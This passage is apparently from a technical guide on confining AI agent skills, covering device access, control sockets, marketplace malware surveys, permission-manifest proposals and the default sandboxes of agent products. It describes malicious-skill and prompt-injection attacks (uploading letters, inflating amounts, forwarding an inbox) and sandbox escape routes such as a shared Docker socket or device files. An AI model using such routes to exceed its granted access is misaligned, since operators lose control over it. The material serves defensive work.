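On Linux, many devices appear as files in the directory /dev. OpenClaw's *Camera capture* explains that OpenClaw on Linux records from files whose names begin with /dev/video, and that users on common distributions get access by joining a group called video. Group membership applies to every program the account runs, so a sandbox that lets code read the whole disk may also give it access to the camera unless the sandbox treats /dev separately. OpenClaw's own camera feature is off by default on Linux, but that setting does not stop a script from opening the device file itself.

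Other hardware has no file that a path rule could name. OpenClaw finds a Linux computer's location through GeoClue, a background service that it reaches over D-Bus, a message system for local programs. On macOS, programs reach the camera and the clipboard through system services. A Seatbelt profile that denies everything by default blocks these services unless a later rule allows them. A profile that only lists forbidden files and addresses would leave them open. Requests to local services never leave the machine, so a proxy that filters internet traffic can't block them either.

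The harness itself may give the agent access to devices. Claude Code, for example, has a computer-use feature that opens apps and controls the screen. Anthropic notes that it runs on the user's actual desktop, with a permission prompt for each app. If the user approves the mail program, the model can read messages on the screen even though the sandbox blocks the mail folder.

### Device files and device control groups

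A Linux sandbox can give a command its own /dev with only a few entries. Bubblewrap has an option that creates one with harmless files such as /dev/null, which discards whatever a program writes to it, and /dev/urandom, a source of random numbers. Mounting other filesystems with the nodev option makes the kernel refuse to open device files on them. Making /dev read-only is not enough, because a read-only mount protects ordinary files and directories but still lets a program send commands to a device.

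Control groups, the kernel feature that containers use to limit memory and processor time, can restrict devices too. Suppose a skill loads software onto a circuit board through a USB serial adapter. An operator could limit the skill to that adapter like this:

1. The operator looks up the adapter's type and numbers. The first USB serial adapter on a Linux machine is normally character device 188:0, where 188 stands for the driver and 0 for the individual device.
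2. The container runtime adds that device file to the container's /dev.
3. The runtime sets a rule that allows reading and writing 188:0.
4. When a process in the container opens a device, the kernel compares the device's type and numbers, and the kind of access, with the rules. It refuses anything they don't allow.

Docker's privileged mode, which Daytona uses, removes this limit and exposes all the host's devices. If someone unplugs the adapter and connects a different one, the rule may also allow access to the new one, because it may receive the same numbers. The kernel checks only when a process opens a device, so a command can keep using a device that the harness opened and passed to it. Setting these rules normally takes administrator rights, so they are more practical for containers than for the process sandboxes on laptops.

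### Consent prompts on macOS and phones

macOS, iOS and Android ask the user before a program first uses the camera, microphone or location, and macOS also requires permission for screen recording. The prompt names a program, and the system records the answer for that program. With an agent, the program named may not be the one that wants the access.

Phone users grant permissions to an app as a whole. If a user lets the OpenClaw app use the camera, the phone allows every camera request the app makes and cannot identify which skill caused it. The app can therefore become a confused deputy, using its permission on behalf of a skill the user did not have in mind when granting it.

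On a Mac, a script started from the command line usually has no permission of its own. macOS generally attributes its requests for device access to the app responsible for starting it, such as the terminal. If the accountant once let the terminal use the microphone for a dictation tool, an agent started there and the scripts it runs may be able to use the microphone without a new prompt.

The app to which macOS attributes the screen-recording permission can change with how a program starts, and this description is based on macOS's usual behaviour, not tests with agents. The accountant can check by having the agent run a harmless screenshot command. If a prompt appears, it names the app that will hold the permission. If no prompt appears and the screenshot shows other windows, the permission had already been granted, and the accountant can revoke it in the system's privacy settings.

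### Graphics processors

Many legitimate jobs, such as transcribing recordings or training a model, need a graphics processor (GPU). Code uses the GPU through a driver, the software that controls the hardware. Much of this driver normally runs in the host's kernel. The driver is large and complex, and a flaw in it could give untrusted code control of the host.

Programs control a device driver mainly through one system call, ioctl, which takes a request number and often the memory address of more data. Seccomp cannot read the data at that address, so it cannot reliably distinguish a driver's safe operations from its risky ones.

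OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox runtime for agents, places the GPU device inside a container. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026) claims that this leaves the file, network and system-call restrictions unchanged. Even if that is accurate, the code can reach a driver in the host's kernel that it could not reach before.

gVisor adds a proxy driver inside the sandbox. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the proxy passes an application's requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host. It supports most programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on GPUs, but only with selected driver versions. Support has grown since gVisor (2023) reported testing only some programs built with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on four GPU models.

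gVisor still handles the program's other system calls, so using a GPU does not remove that protection. But the host's driver still processes the GPU requests, and the design proposal, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), rules out adding any isolation between GPU workloads beyond what the driver and hardware provide. Operators therefore need to keep the host's driver up to date. If two skills share a GPU, only the driver and hardware keep their data apart.

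A microVM can move the driver out of the host's kernel. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental option that uses VFIO, a Linux feature for assigning a device directly to a virtual machine. The host's driver releases the GPU, and code inside the sandbox controls it directly. A driver flaw would then compromise the guest kernel first. But a GPU can read and write memory directly, so the boundary also depends on the IOMMU, a hardware component that confines the device to the virtual machine's memory.

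| Arrangement | Where the driver runs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPU in a container (OpenShell) | Host kernel | The code calls the host's driver directly |
| GPU through gVisor's proxy | Host kernel | Flaws in the host's driver still matter, and only some versions work |
| GPU assigned to a microVM (Docker) | Guest kernel | It needs an x86-64 Linux host and an NVIDIA GPU that nothing else is using |

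Docker's requirement excludes most laptops, because their only GPU also runs the display. If the operator knows in advance what computation the code needs, the operator can instead keep the GPU outside the sandbox. A program on the host could offer a single function, such as transcription, and the sandboxed code would send it recordings. The code would never call the GPU driver directly, but anything the host program did at the code's request would count towards the code's reach. This approach does not help a skill that writes its own GPU programs.

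### Control sockets

A control socket is a local connection point through which a process can direct a more powerful program on the host. On Linux and macOS it often appears as a file. Access to it can be dangerous even though it contains no data, because the program at the other end carries out requests with its own permissions.

A container engine's socket is the clearest example of a risky local control interface, because Docker's socket controls a service that normally runs with administrator rights. An earlier version of Docker Sandboxes could share the host's socket with an agent. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warned that this would give the agent full access to the service and could let it escape the sandbox.

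OpenClaw's default sandbox also uses the Docker socket to start its containers. This is safe as long as the socket stays with the harness, outside the containers. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* says that sharing the socket with a container "effectively hands host control to the sandbox" and that operators should do so only intentionally. A packaged copy of the documentation says that OpenClaw blocks attempts to share the socket or /dev. Because the two accounts differ, an operator should check which files the container can access.

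A display server draws windows and delivers keystrokes to them. Under X11, the older display system on Linux, a connected program can generally observe and control other programs' windows. Wayland, its successor, isolates programs from each other and usually requires the user's consent for screen capture. A credential agent, such as the SSH agent, doesn't reveal its keys but gives callers valid signatures in the user's name.

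File rules do not reliably control sockets. A program can connect to a socket in a read-only directory, and some Linux sockets have no file. The kernel ties sockets without files to a network namespace, so a sandbox with its own network namespace cannot reach the host's sockets of this kind.

Sandboxed code can have access to a local service's files and still be unable to connect to the service. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* reports a test in which sandboxed code could read and write the credential agent's directories, but signing a Git commit still failed. A seccomp filter was blocking the creation of all Unix sockets, including the one needed to reach the agent. The filter acts before the program supplies a path, so Linux users cannot allow just one socket by name. They have to either allow all Unix sockets or run the signing command outside the sandbox, which is usually the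 smaller exception.

This filter is an optional component of Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, so an operator who relies on it should check that it is installed. Docker commands do not work inside the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests exempting them. Every exempted command has the full power of the Docker engine, and permission rules are the main remaining control.

The safest rule is never to expose a control socket to untrusted code. If a job needs the service that the socket controls, the operator can run a separate copy of the service inside the sandbox, as Docker Sandboxes now does, or provide a small program on the host that accepts only the requests the job needs.

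### Phones and computers paired with an agent

OpenClaw can also use other devices, called nodes. The user pairs a phone or computer with the Gateway, the central program that passes the agent's requests to the paired device. OpenClaw's *Node device commands* lists what a phone can make available, including its camera, location, contacts, photos and, on Android, notifications and text messages.

OpenClaw's *Node command policy* allows a command only if the device declares it, the operator has approved it for that device, and the Gateway's allow-list includes it. The device's own permissions also apply. If an update adds commands, they stay blocked until the operator approves them. However, the initial approval can be automatic when OpenClaw verifies a new machine over SSH.

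| Access | Default on the device | Default at the Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Taking photos and video | On in the iPhone app; off on Macs, Linux and new Android installations | Blocked until the operator adds the command |
| Reading the location | Off | Allowed on iPhones, Android, Macs and Windows |
| Reading contacts and calendars on a phone | Offered, subject to the phone's permissions | Allowed |
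| Viewing a computer's desktop | Sharing is on | Allowed once the operator approves it for that computer |

By default, the Gateway blocks access to an iPhone's camera, and a setting on the phone blocks access to its location. If the user turns location on for one travel question, later tasks can also read it until the user turns it off.

The defaults can also change. OpenClaw's *Command policy*, which appears to be an earlier copy of the policy, listed live desktop viewing among the privacy-sensitive commands that need a separate opt-in. The newer page leaves it off that list, so operators should recheck their settings after an update.

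Some limits apply even after the user grants access. OpenClaw can use a phone's camera only while its app is open on the screen. OpenClaw's *Location command* explains that when an Android user turns precise location off, the app places the phone on a two-kilometre grid with random offsets and reports an uncertainty of at least 2,000 metres. Turning precise location off does not recall locations the app has already shared.

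In OpenClaw, the sandbox determines where tools run, while a separate tool policy determines which tools the agent can call, so the sandbox does not control access to paired devices. A script in a container with no network cannot contact a paired phone, but the model can still call the tool that does. To block all device access, an operator therefore has to deny the whole group of node tools. The policy applies to an agent rather than a skill, so a skill that needs the camera should have its own agent.

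Home devices such as lamps and locks usually take commands over the local network or through their maker's online service. Network rules can block both routes, but allowing access to the maker's service may let the agent's code control every device in the account.

### How often skills use hardware

Evidence about devices is thinner than evidence about files and networks. Most of it comes from product documentation, which describes what a setting should do but not how well it resists an attack. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured demand for device access. Its permission system for skills has a hardware group that covers the camera, microphone, screen and input devices, and it rates these permissions "dangerous" or "system" rather than "normal". It has no separate entries for GPUs, USB equipment or the clipboard.

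One study examined 1,260 skills from a public marketplace and counted the resources that their instructions explicitly told an agent to use. Of 1,408 mentions, 29 concerned the screen, two concerned input devices, and none concerned the camera or microphone. The count could miss hardware that a script uses but the instructions don't mention, and the sample deliberately included the most popular skills in each category. Even so, the results suggest that an operator could deny access to this kind of hardware by default and disrupt few skills.

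SkillGuard enforces the permissions in the harness, before a tool call runs. For shell commands, it uses a model to infer which permissions a script needs. If the model overlooked a camera request, only the operating system could block it. Pan and colleagues give no separate attack results for hardware, so it is unknown how well the hardware permissions resist attack.

### The invoice skill's device rule

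The invoice skill needs no devices, so its rule is "none". On Linux, its script should get a minimal /dev, which still includes a source of random numbers for encrypted connections. It should have no access to the GPU, the clipboard, the display server or any credential agent. The only local connection it needs is the relay to the network proxy.

If the accountant's agent has a paired phone, its tool policy should also deny the node tools while it does this job. The script should not open the finished spreadsheet either, since that would mean controlling a desktop program. The accountant can open it manually.

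## How skills are sorted by trust and confined

The accountant could write a tight rule for the invoice skill because its job is small and known in advance. An operator with forty installed skills has to decide which need their own boundary and which can share one. The decision depends on who wrote each skill and how much harm it could do with its access. Surveys of public marketplaces show that these two considerations often support different decisions.

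### What marketplace skills can do

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. They sampled by popularity, leaving out the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and the ones nobody installs. A language model read every file in each skill and recorded each capability it found evidence of. A capability here is something the skill appears able to do, whether or not it is a flaw or is meant to cause harm.

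Half of the skills showed evidence of running shell commands. The model found file reading in 35%, file writing and network access in 31% each, and access to credentials in 13%. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the researchers class as elevated.

These percentages estimate what skills are built to do, which is usually much less than they could do. A skill that runs a shell command can use it to read files or open connections, even if its text mentions neither. The researchers also ran nearly every skill once in an isolated sandbox and saw only about one in twelve use a shell. That figure is a minimum, because a single session uses few of a skill's abilities.

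The sample does not represent either marketplace as a whole, and one publisher contributed 266 of the skills. Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside party has checked its labels. The percentages are therefore best read as rough proportions.

### Flaws and malice

A flaw is a weakness that could cause harm without the author intending it, for example by letting an attacker misuse an honest skill. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for patterns of such flaws with a scanner that combined static analysis and a language model, and found at least one in about a quarter of the skills. According to Li and colleagues, the 14 patterns fell into four groups: prompt injection, data exfiltration, privilege escalation and supply-chain risks. Pandey and colleagues count 31,132 skills, while Li and colleagues count 42,447,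 which probably includes skills that the study collected but did not analyse. About 13% of the scanner's alarms were false, and a pattern in a skill's text does not prove that anyone could exploit it.

Showing that a skill is malicious requires stronger evidence. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills and used static analysis to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They ran these in monitored containers stocked with fake credentials and confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16% of the collection. The true number could be higher, because they ran only the flagged skills.

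Pandey and colleagues' scanner judged 338 of its 6,309 skills malicious or suspicious, which is 5.4% and more than thirty times the confirmed rate. The rate is higher partly because about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly labelled as hacking tools, which also have legitimate uses. The verdicts also came from a model's scores, and human review of the flagged skills was still under way, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The researchers read 140 of the 5,971 cleared skills in full and found no missed threats. With a sample that small, up to about 2.1% of the cleared skills, or about 125, could still be malicious.

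The rate also depends on when it is measured. During the ClawHavoc campaign in early 2026, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on OpenClaw's marketplace, and 335 came from that campaign. Even a small share of skills can affect many people. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign that stole SSH keys and cloud credentials and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

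An operator can't assume that a marketplace has filtered these out. Li and colleagues report that the major marketplaces require no security review before publication. The skillsmp site says it scans skills automatically at installation, yet Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 6.6% of its skills. The figure was 3.6% on ClawHub, which documents no mandatory review. This comparison gives no sign that scanning works, but it doesn't show that scanning is useless, because they sampled the two sites differently. Popularity did not predict safety on skillsmp, and predicted it only weakly on ClawHub.

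### Origin and sensitivity

Pandey and colleagues also scored each skill's exposure, meaning how severe the consequences of its access could be. Of the 1,621 skills in the top two exposure levels, 1,306 were not judged malicious. An operator who confines only suspicious skills would leave about four-fifths of these high-exposure skills unconfined.

Origin and sensitivity are therefore separate reasons to confine a skill. The operator knows little about a stranger's intentions or competence, so origin matters. Sensitivity matters even when the author means well, because authors make mistakes and a model following a good skill can still act on a prompt injection in a document it reads. The table lists the confinement needed for each combination.

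| | Ordinary access | Sensitive access |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted author** | A skill from the firm's own IT staff that formats reports. A shared sandbox limited to the workspace is enough to contain mistakes. | An in-house skill that pays suppliers. It needs its own sandbox, a credential broker that permits only the required requests, and a person's approval for each payment. |
| **Third-party author** | A stranger's skill that tidies text. It needs the files it works on, with no network and no credentials. | A stranger's skill that pays suppliers. It needs everything the in-house version needs, a key with a low spending limit, and a review of each new version. Often the operator should decline to install it. |

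A text formatter written by a stranger belongs in the lower left only while a boundary limits its access. Without one, its script has the same access as the payment skill's script. The operator should therefore classify each skill by the access its job requires and restrict it to that access.

The invoice skill comes from a stranger and falls between the two columns. It handles no payments and needs no login, but it reads suppliers' bank details. The file and network rules in the previous sections already treat its read access as sensitive.

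A skill can also move to another row. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over a trusted author's account inherits everyone who has installed the skill. Software that the skill depends on can change too. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that declared dependencies, 99% had at least one that was not pinned to a version. An agent may also write a new skill for itself, perhaps after reading a malicious document. The operator should treat such a skill as third-party, because nobody has vouched for it.

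### Which skills share a sandbox

An operator can give every skill its own sandbox, use one sandbox for a whole session, or group skills into trust tiers with one sandbox per tier. Sharing a sandbox reduces setup and lets skills exchange files easily, but it also gives each skill access to more.

Suppose *n* skills share a sandbox, and let *N*₁ to *N*ₙ be the sets of resources that they need. For all of them to work, the sandbox has to allow at least:

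*R* = *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₙ

Each skill can then use everything in *R*, including resources that only the others need. If the invoice skill shares a sandbox with one that sends email, the invoice script can reach the mail server and could send the invoices to anyone. Pandey and colleagues found that 397 skills, about 6% of their sample, had both credential access and network access. Many more had one or the other, and a shared sandbox can combine them even when no single skill has both.

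| One sandbox per | What skills can get from each other | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Only what the operator or the model passes between them, if each sandbox starts clean | Sensitive skills, and strangers' skills that handle private data |
| Session | Files, caches, running processes, network destinations and any credentials in the sandbox | A short job that uses a few skills with similar needs |
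| Trust tier | The same as for a session, plus leftovers from earlier jobs if the sandbox persists | Many ordinary skills from authors the operator trusts equally |

If tiers are based only on origin, the firm's payment skill and its report formatter share the trusted tier, so a document that tricks the agent during formatting could lead it to use the payment skill's access. Tiers should also reflect sensitivity, and a sensitive skill is usually better off in its own tier, since two sensitive skills rarely need the same access.

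Even when skills run in separate sandboxes, text from one skill stays in the model's context and can influence how it uses the next. The skill specification includes a field for requesting that a skill run in a separate context, but Li and colleagues note that the specification doesn't require harnesses to comply. Skills can also affect each other through files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which hold standing instructions that agents load at startup. A skill that can write to one of these files can influence later sessions even when nobody uses that skill. To keep skills separate, operators need to make these files read-only.

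### Declared tools and actual limits

The list of tools in a skill's header is an unreliable basis for building its sandbox. Harnesses do not have to enforce the list, and Pandey and colleagues found that these lists seldom match what skills do.

Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any tools. Of these, 457 (59%) left out at least one kind of access that the scanner found in the skill, and 304 (39%) listed at least one kind that the scanner did not find. Some did both, and only 166 lists matched. The format has no term for credentials or environment variables, so the comparison excluded them. Skills on ClawHub declared tools more often than those on skillsmp but understated their access far more often, in 88% of cases compared with 31%.

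If a skill omits the shell from its tool list, the list misleads reviewers, but the harness still requires approval before it runs a command. If a skill lists a tool that it doesn't need, the harness may stop requiring approval for that tool, so only this second error can loosen a control.

Earlier studies of Android apps and browser extensions found that developers mostly requested too many permissions. Those platforms enforced permissions, so an app that requested too few would fail. A skill works even if its list of permissions is incomplete, so its author has no such reason to list everything. If harnesses began to enforce these lists, many existing skills would break, and authors would probably start requesting more permissions than they need.

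Enforced declarations have worked before. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI withdrew in 2024, ran on their providers' servers, and the model could call only the operations listed in a plugin's reviewed manifest. Li and colleagues describe skills as a step backwards from this. They argue that even if a harness runs a skill in a sandbox, neither a user nor an auditing tool can determine whether the sandbox is tight enough, because nothing requires the skill to include a declaration of what it needs.

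### A skill made only of instructions

Three recent proposals would tie a skill's declaration to real limits. Skills with no scripts are hard for all three to handle because they have no process to sandbox. Such skills are common. About half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample scored zero for exposure, and the researchers describe these as prose guidance, reference material and style guides.

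Suppose the accountant installs a third-party skill that consists of a single SKILL.md file. The file tells the agent to read the invoice totals, write a covering letter to the client and save it in a folder called Letters. The model does this with the harness's own file tools, which in Claude Code run outside the shell sandbox.

One harmful version of the skill adds an instruction to upload each letter to an outside website. Another adds an instruction to increase the amounts in the letter. Only the upload requires access that the harmless version doesn't need.

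### SkillGuard's manifest

SkillGuard, the permission system by Pan and colleagues, requires each skill to have a manifest, a file modelled on the one in which Android apps request permissions. Each entry names a capability, such as reading files or posting to the web, and an effect, which is to allow it, ask the user or deny it. An entry can also carry constraints, for instance that the skill may read only within the workspace or under a certain path. SkillGuard applies the manifest through the harness's hooks:

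1. At the start of a session, SkillGuard loads the workspace's default permissions.
2. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the entries in its manifest to the session's policy.
3. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the tool's name into a capability and looks for an entry whose constraints fit the call.
4. If the entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse. Approval for the session keeps the entry's constraints.
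5. For a shell command, a second model reads the command and any scripts it refers to, and lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks each of these against the policy and refuses the command if the analysis fails.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing malicious instructions, some obvious and some blended into the skill's normal work. Two of the researchers wrote the manifests after studying the safe versions. A separate model then judged whether each attack had worked and whether the agent had done the user's task. The table gives the results without and with SkillGuard, with task success taken from the runs with blended attacks.

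| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

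SkillGuard therefore stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and used 24.7% more tokens on average. Most of the benefit came with Gemini CLI and Codex, since Claude Code rarely carried out the attacks even without SkillGuard. This was partly because Claude Code, with this small model, often failed to finish complicated tasks of any kind.

Pan and colleagues call these results a lower bound on SkillGuard's protection, because the tests automatically approved every declared permission and a real user might refuse some. Those refusals may add little protection, given how few testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command. The results could also be too favourable, because researchers carefully wrote the manifests from skills they knew to be safe. Most real authors who declare tools leave something out, and a malicious author would declare whatever the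 attack needs.

The attacks that got through mostly used permissions the skill already had. One used an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to another address, which needs the same permissions as sending ordinary mail. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to particular domains. This would help against uploads to unfamiliar sites but would not stop misuse of the mail service.

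SkillGuard does reasonably well with the letter skill, because it checks tool calls and needs no separate process. It would block the upload, since the manifest for a legitimate letter skill has no entry for posting to the web, but it would let the false amounts through. In a closely similar benchmark case, the agent was instructed to replace politically sensitive words in a document, and SkillGuard had no basis for blocking the change because editing the document was the task.

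A second weakness is that the check, as Pan and colleagues describe it, compares an action with the policy of the whole session, which includes the permissions of every loaded skill. If the accountant also loaded a skill that is allowed to post to the web, the letter skill's upload might pass. They did not test such combinations.

### A capability-based sandbox

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, a system intended to provide a guarantee instead of a lower rate of successful attacks. In SkillFortify, a capability is a pair (*r*, *ℓ*), where *r* is one of eight types of resource, including the file system, the network, the shell and the clipboard, and *ℓ* is one of four levels, in increasing order: none, read, write and admin.

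Let *D* be the set of capabilities that a skill declares, and suppose that an action *a* needs at least the capability (*r*, *ℓ*). The sandbox allows the action only if:

*D* contains some (*r*, *ℓ′*) with *ℓ* ≤ *ℓ′*

A skill with write access to the file system can also read files, but it needs a separate capability to use the network. A skill that calls another can pass on only the capabilities it holds, so access never increases along a chain of skills.

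The confinement theorem states that no action by a skill can exceed the capabilities it declared. It rests on these assumptions:

- The skill has no ambient authority, so declared capabilities are its only source of access.
- The skill can't forge a capability.
- The sandbox checks every action.
- The sandbox has no flaws that would let code escape.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, because a sandbox that refuses every undeclared action permits only declared ones. Making the assumptions true is harder, because ordinary processes on a laptop have ambient authority and any sandbox may have flaws. Bhardwaj presents the theorem as a specification for a future sandbox. The current version of SkillFortify doesn't confine anything at runtime.

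It does analyse skills before installation. It infers the capabilities a skill needs from signs such as web addresses, shell commands and words for file operations, and compares these capabilities with the ones the skill declares. On a benchmark of 540 skills, it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. But Bhardwaj generated the benchmark himself, and he notes that real skills would be a harder test because they often run interpreters and use the network for good reasons. The analysis can also miss commands and addresses that a skill builds only when it runs.

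The capabilities are too broad for the invoice skill. It must write a spreadsheet, so it needs write access to "the file system", and the check would also let it delete the invoices or overwrite another client's records. Hardy's capabilities, by contrast, each referred to a single file. A skill's author could also declare the highest level for everything, and the theorem would still hold. Bhardwaj's dependency resolver partly addresses this by rejecting any skill that needs capabilities outside a set the operator allows.

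The theorem also leaves a gap for the letter skill. It covers actions that a skill performs, but a skill made of prose only gives instructions, and the model performs the actions. A sandbox would have to track which skill the model is following at each moment and limit the harness's tools to that skill's capabilities. If it could do so, it would block the upload, because the letter skill has no network capability. The analysis before installation could also catch the upload if the instructions contain the website's address. Neither method would catch the false amounts, because writing the letter is within the skill's declared access.

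### Untrusted until verified

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) treats a skill as untrusted code until the operator, or someone the operator authorises, has verified it. A digital signature isn't enough, because it shows who endorsed the skill, not how it behaves. Every skill has a verification level, which determines when the agent must ask before taking an irreversible action such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file from someone else's server.

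| Level | What someone has established | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | A person or a fixed policy decides on each one |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has read the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | Automatic approval for actions on the list; a decision on the rest |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that try to do damage | As above, but the session stops if the log doesn't match what changed |
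| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

Metere calls the formal level aspirational. Reversible actions, such as file changes, go ahead at every level through a buffer that lets the harness restore the earlier state.

The operator sets the levels before a session starts, and the harness can't raise them afterwards. The agent can't edit a skill without approval, and an edited skill has to go through verification again. This prevents approval of one version from carrying over to the next. It also rules out updating skills during a session, which Claude Code does.

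Metere's capabilities are narrower than Bhardwaj's because each is limited to a particular path, host or command. The invoice skill, for example, could have permission to overwrite one spreadsheet and contact one website. But the checks apply only to the agent's tool calls, so the operating system still has to limit what a script does once the harness has started it. A verified skill therefore needs a sandbox as much as an unverified one.

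The check for the "tested" level compares two lists after a run. Let *D* be the changes to a set of files, and *S* the actions that the log records as approved and completed, each described by its type and target. The skill passes if *D* = *S*. If the invoice script deleted an invoice without approval, the deletion would appear in *D* but not in *S*, and the skill would fail.

Metere ran 27,000 simulations, some of them with deliberate faults such as a deletion missing from the log. The check caught every fault and raised no false alarms. This is weak evidence of safety, because the check detects these kinds of fault by definition. In a second experiment, ten families of models produced 4,816 adversarial requests and a similar number of legitimate ones. Metere's open-source software blocked 76.3% of the adversarial requests and none of the legitimate ones. He says the adversarial requests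 it missed contained no real attack. He works for the company that develops the software, and the paper reports no independent test.

The rule depends on someone who can verify skills. Metere acknowledges that leaving every skill unverified would bring back approval fatigue. A company can assign reviewers, but the accountant has nobody to ask and can't judge a script alone. For such a user, the rule is mainly a reason to install few skills and keep the unverified ones away from anything irreversible.

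Metere's rule would stop the letter skill's upload or at least bring it to the accountant's attention. He writes in one place that the harness refuses undeclared capabilities, and in another that a person decides. The false amounts would pass without a prompt, because saving a letter is reversible. They would also pass the comparison of *D* and *S*, which ignores what a file contains. Metere lists this among the failures his check can't detect. Testing is also less informative for a prose skill than for a script, because another model, or the same model with a different client's documents, may follow the same instructions differently.

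None of the three proposals can reliably tell which of the skills in a model's context led to an action. The accountant can avoid the problem by using the letter skill in a session with no other skills loaded. The harness's tools in that session should be able to read the totals and write to the Letters folder, and the web tools should be off, so that the upload would fail regardless of the skill's instructions. To catch false amounts, the accountant has to compare each letter with the spreadsheet before sending it.

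## Default settings in agent products and the cost of stricter ones

The accountant had to set up the letter skill's restrictions by hand. The documented defaults of the main products vary: some sandbox every command, and others sandbox none until the user asks. None applies stricter limits by default because a stranger wrote a skill or because it has sensitive access, such as to credentials or payments, although it would be reasonable to expect this.

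### Defaults at first start

A default applies unless the operator changes it, while a recommendation protects only the people who follow it. For example, Anthropic tells users who turn off all permission prompts in Claude Code to always run it in a container, a virtual machine or the standalone sandbox runtime. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code won't start with prompts off under the administrator account, but it doesn't require a container.

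The first table lists only shipped defaults, with the date of the documentation used for each entry. The main source for the Codex entries is OpenAI's *Sandbox*, and the main source for the OpenClaw entry is OpenClaw's *Configuration*.

| Product and date | Sandbox on at first start | Default file access | Default network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local (May–June 2026) | Yes | Reads almost everything, writes to the workspace and temporary folders | None |
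| Codex, cloud (June 2026) | Yes | The task's container | None once the agent starts work |
| Claude Code, local (October 2026) | No | Whatever the account can reach | Whatever the account can reach |
| Claude Code, cloud (autumn 2026) | Yes | The session's virtual machine | An allow-list |
| claude.ai, when it runs code (2026) | Yes | A temporary container, with none of the user's own files | Not specified in Anthropic's account |
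| Claude Cowork (2026) | Yes | The folder the user picks and a .claude settings folder | An allow-list |
| OpenClaw (September 2026) | No | Whatever the account can reach | Whatever the account can reach |

Local Codex may start in read-only mode until the user confirms that they trust the folder. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, shipped in 2025 with its sandbox off, but turned it on when the user chose to skip all confirmations. Google may have changed this since, so operators should check their version.

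The differences between Anthropic's products come largely from assumptions about the user. Anthropic says the typical Claude Code user is a developer who can read a shell command and judge its risk. An accountant who installs Claude Code gets the defaults designed for that developer. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge the risk of shell commands, so it gave Cowork a boundary that is always on.

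The second table covers the same products and dates.

| Product | Third-party skills | If the sandbox is unavailable | Who can loosen it or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local | Same boundary, with a separate approval setting for skill scripts | Codex warns at startup on Linux, and refuses commands whose file rules it can't enforce | The user, within any limits an administrator sets |
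| Codex, cloud | Same container | The code has nowhere else to run | The operator can open the network; OpenAI runs the container |
| Claude Code, local | Same treatment as other code | Commands run without a sandbox | The user, unless an administrator locks the setting |
| Claude Code, cloud | Same virtual machine | The code has nowhere else to run | Anthropic runs the machine |
| claude.ai | Same container | The code has nowhere else to run | Anthropic runs the container |
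| Claude Cowork | Same virtual machine | The agent can still reply, but its code runs only in the machine | The user picks the folder, and an administrator can limit the choice |
| OpenClaw | Same treatment as other code | One setup script may switch the sandbox off | The operator |

The third column's entries for the hosted products are based on where the code runs, not on a documented rule. An organisation can also run Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own servers, but it then has to provide the isolation and network limits itself.

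Codex comes closest to treating skills separately. OpenAI lets an operator keep some kinds of approval prompt and reject others automatically, and prompts for scripts in skills are one of these kinds. The setting affects whether a script runs, but a script that runs has the same access as any other command.

Codex also always asks before it calls an outside tool whose developer has labelled it destructive. This helps when developers label their tools accurately, but a tool from an unknown developer can delete records without the label, much as a skill can omit the shell from its list of tools.

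OpenClaw lets operators choose one sandbox per session, one per agent, or one for everything. None of these options separates skills, so an operator who wants a stranger's skill in its own sandbox has to create an agent for it and turn sandboxing on.

### How people loosen the boundary

Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw can all run commands without a sandbox, and users often have good reasons to allow it. Codex offers full access through a menu under the chat box in its app and through a command-line flag nicknamed "yolo". With full access, commands run without a sandbox and Codex never asks for approval. A user who only wants fewer interruptions can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox.

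Full access also changes web search. Codex normally searches a stored index of the web, which OpenAI says reduces exposure to prompt injection. With full access, it fetches live pages by default, so the agent reads riskier text while its commands run without limits.

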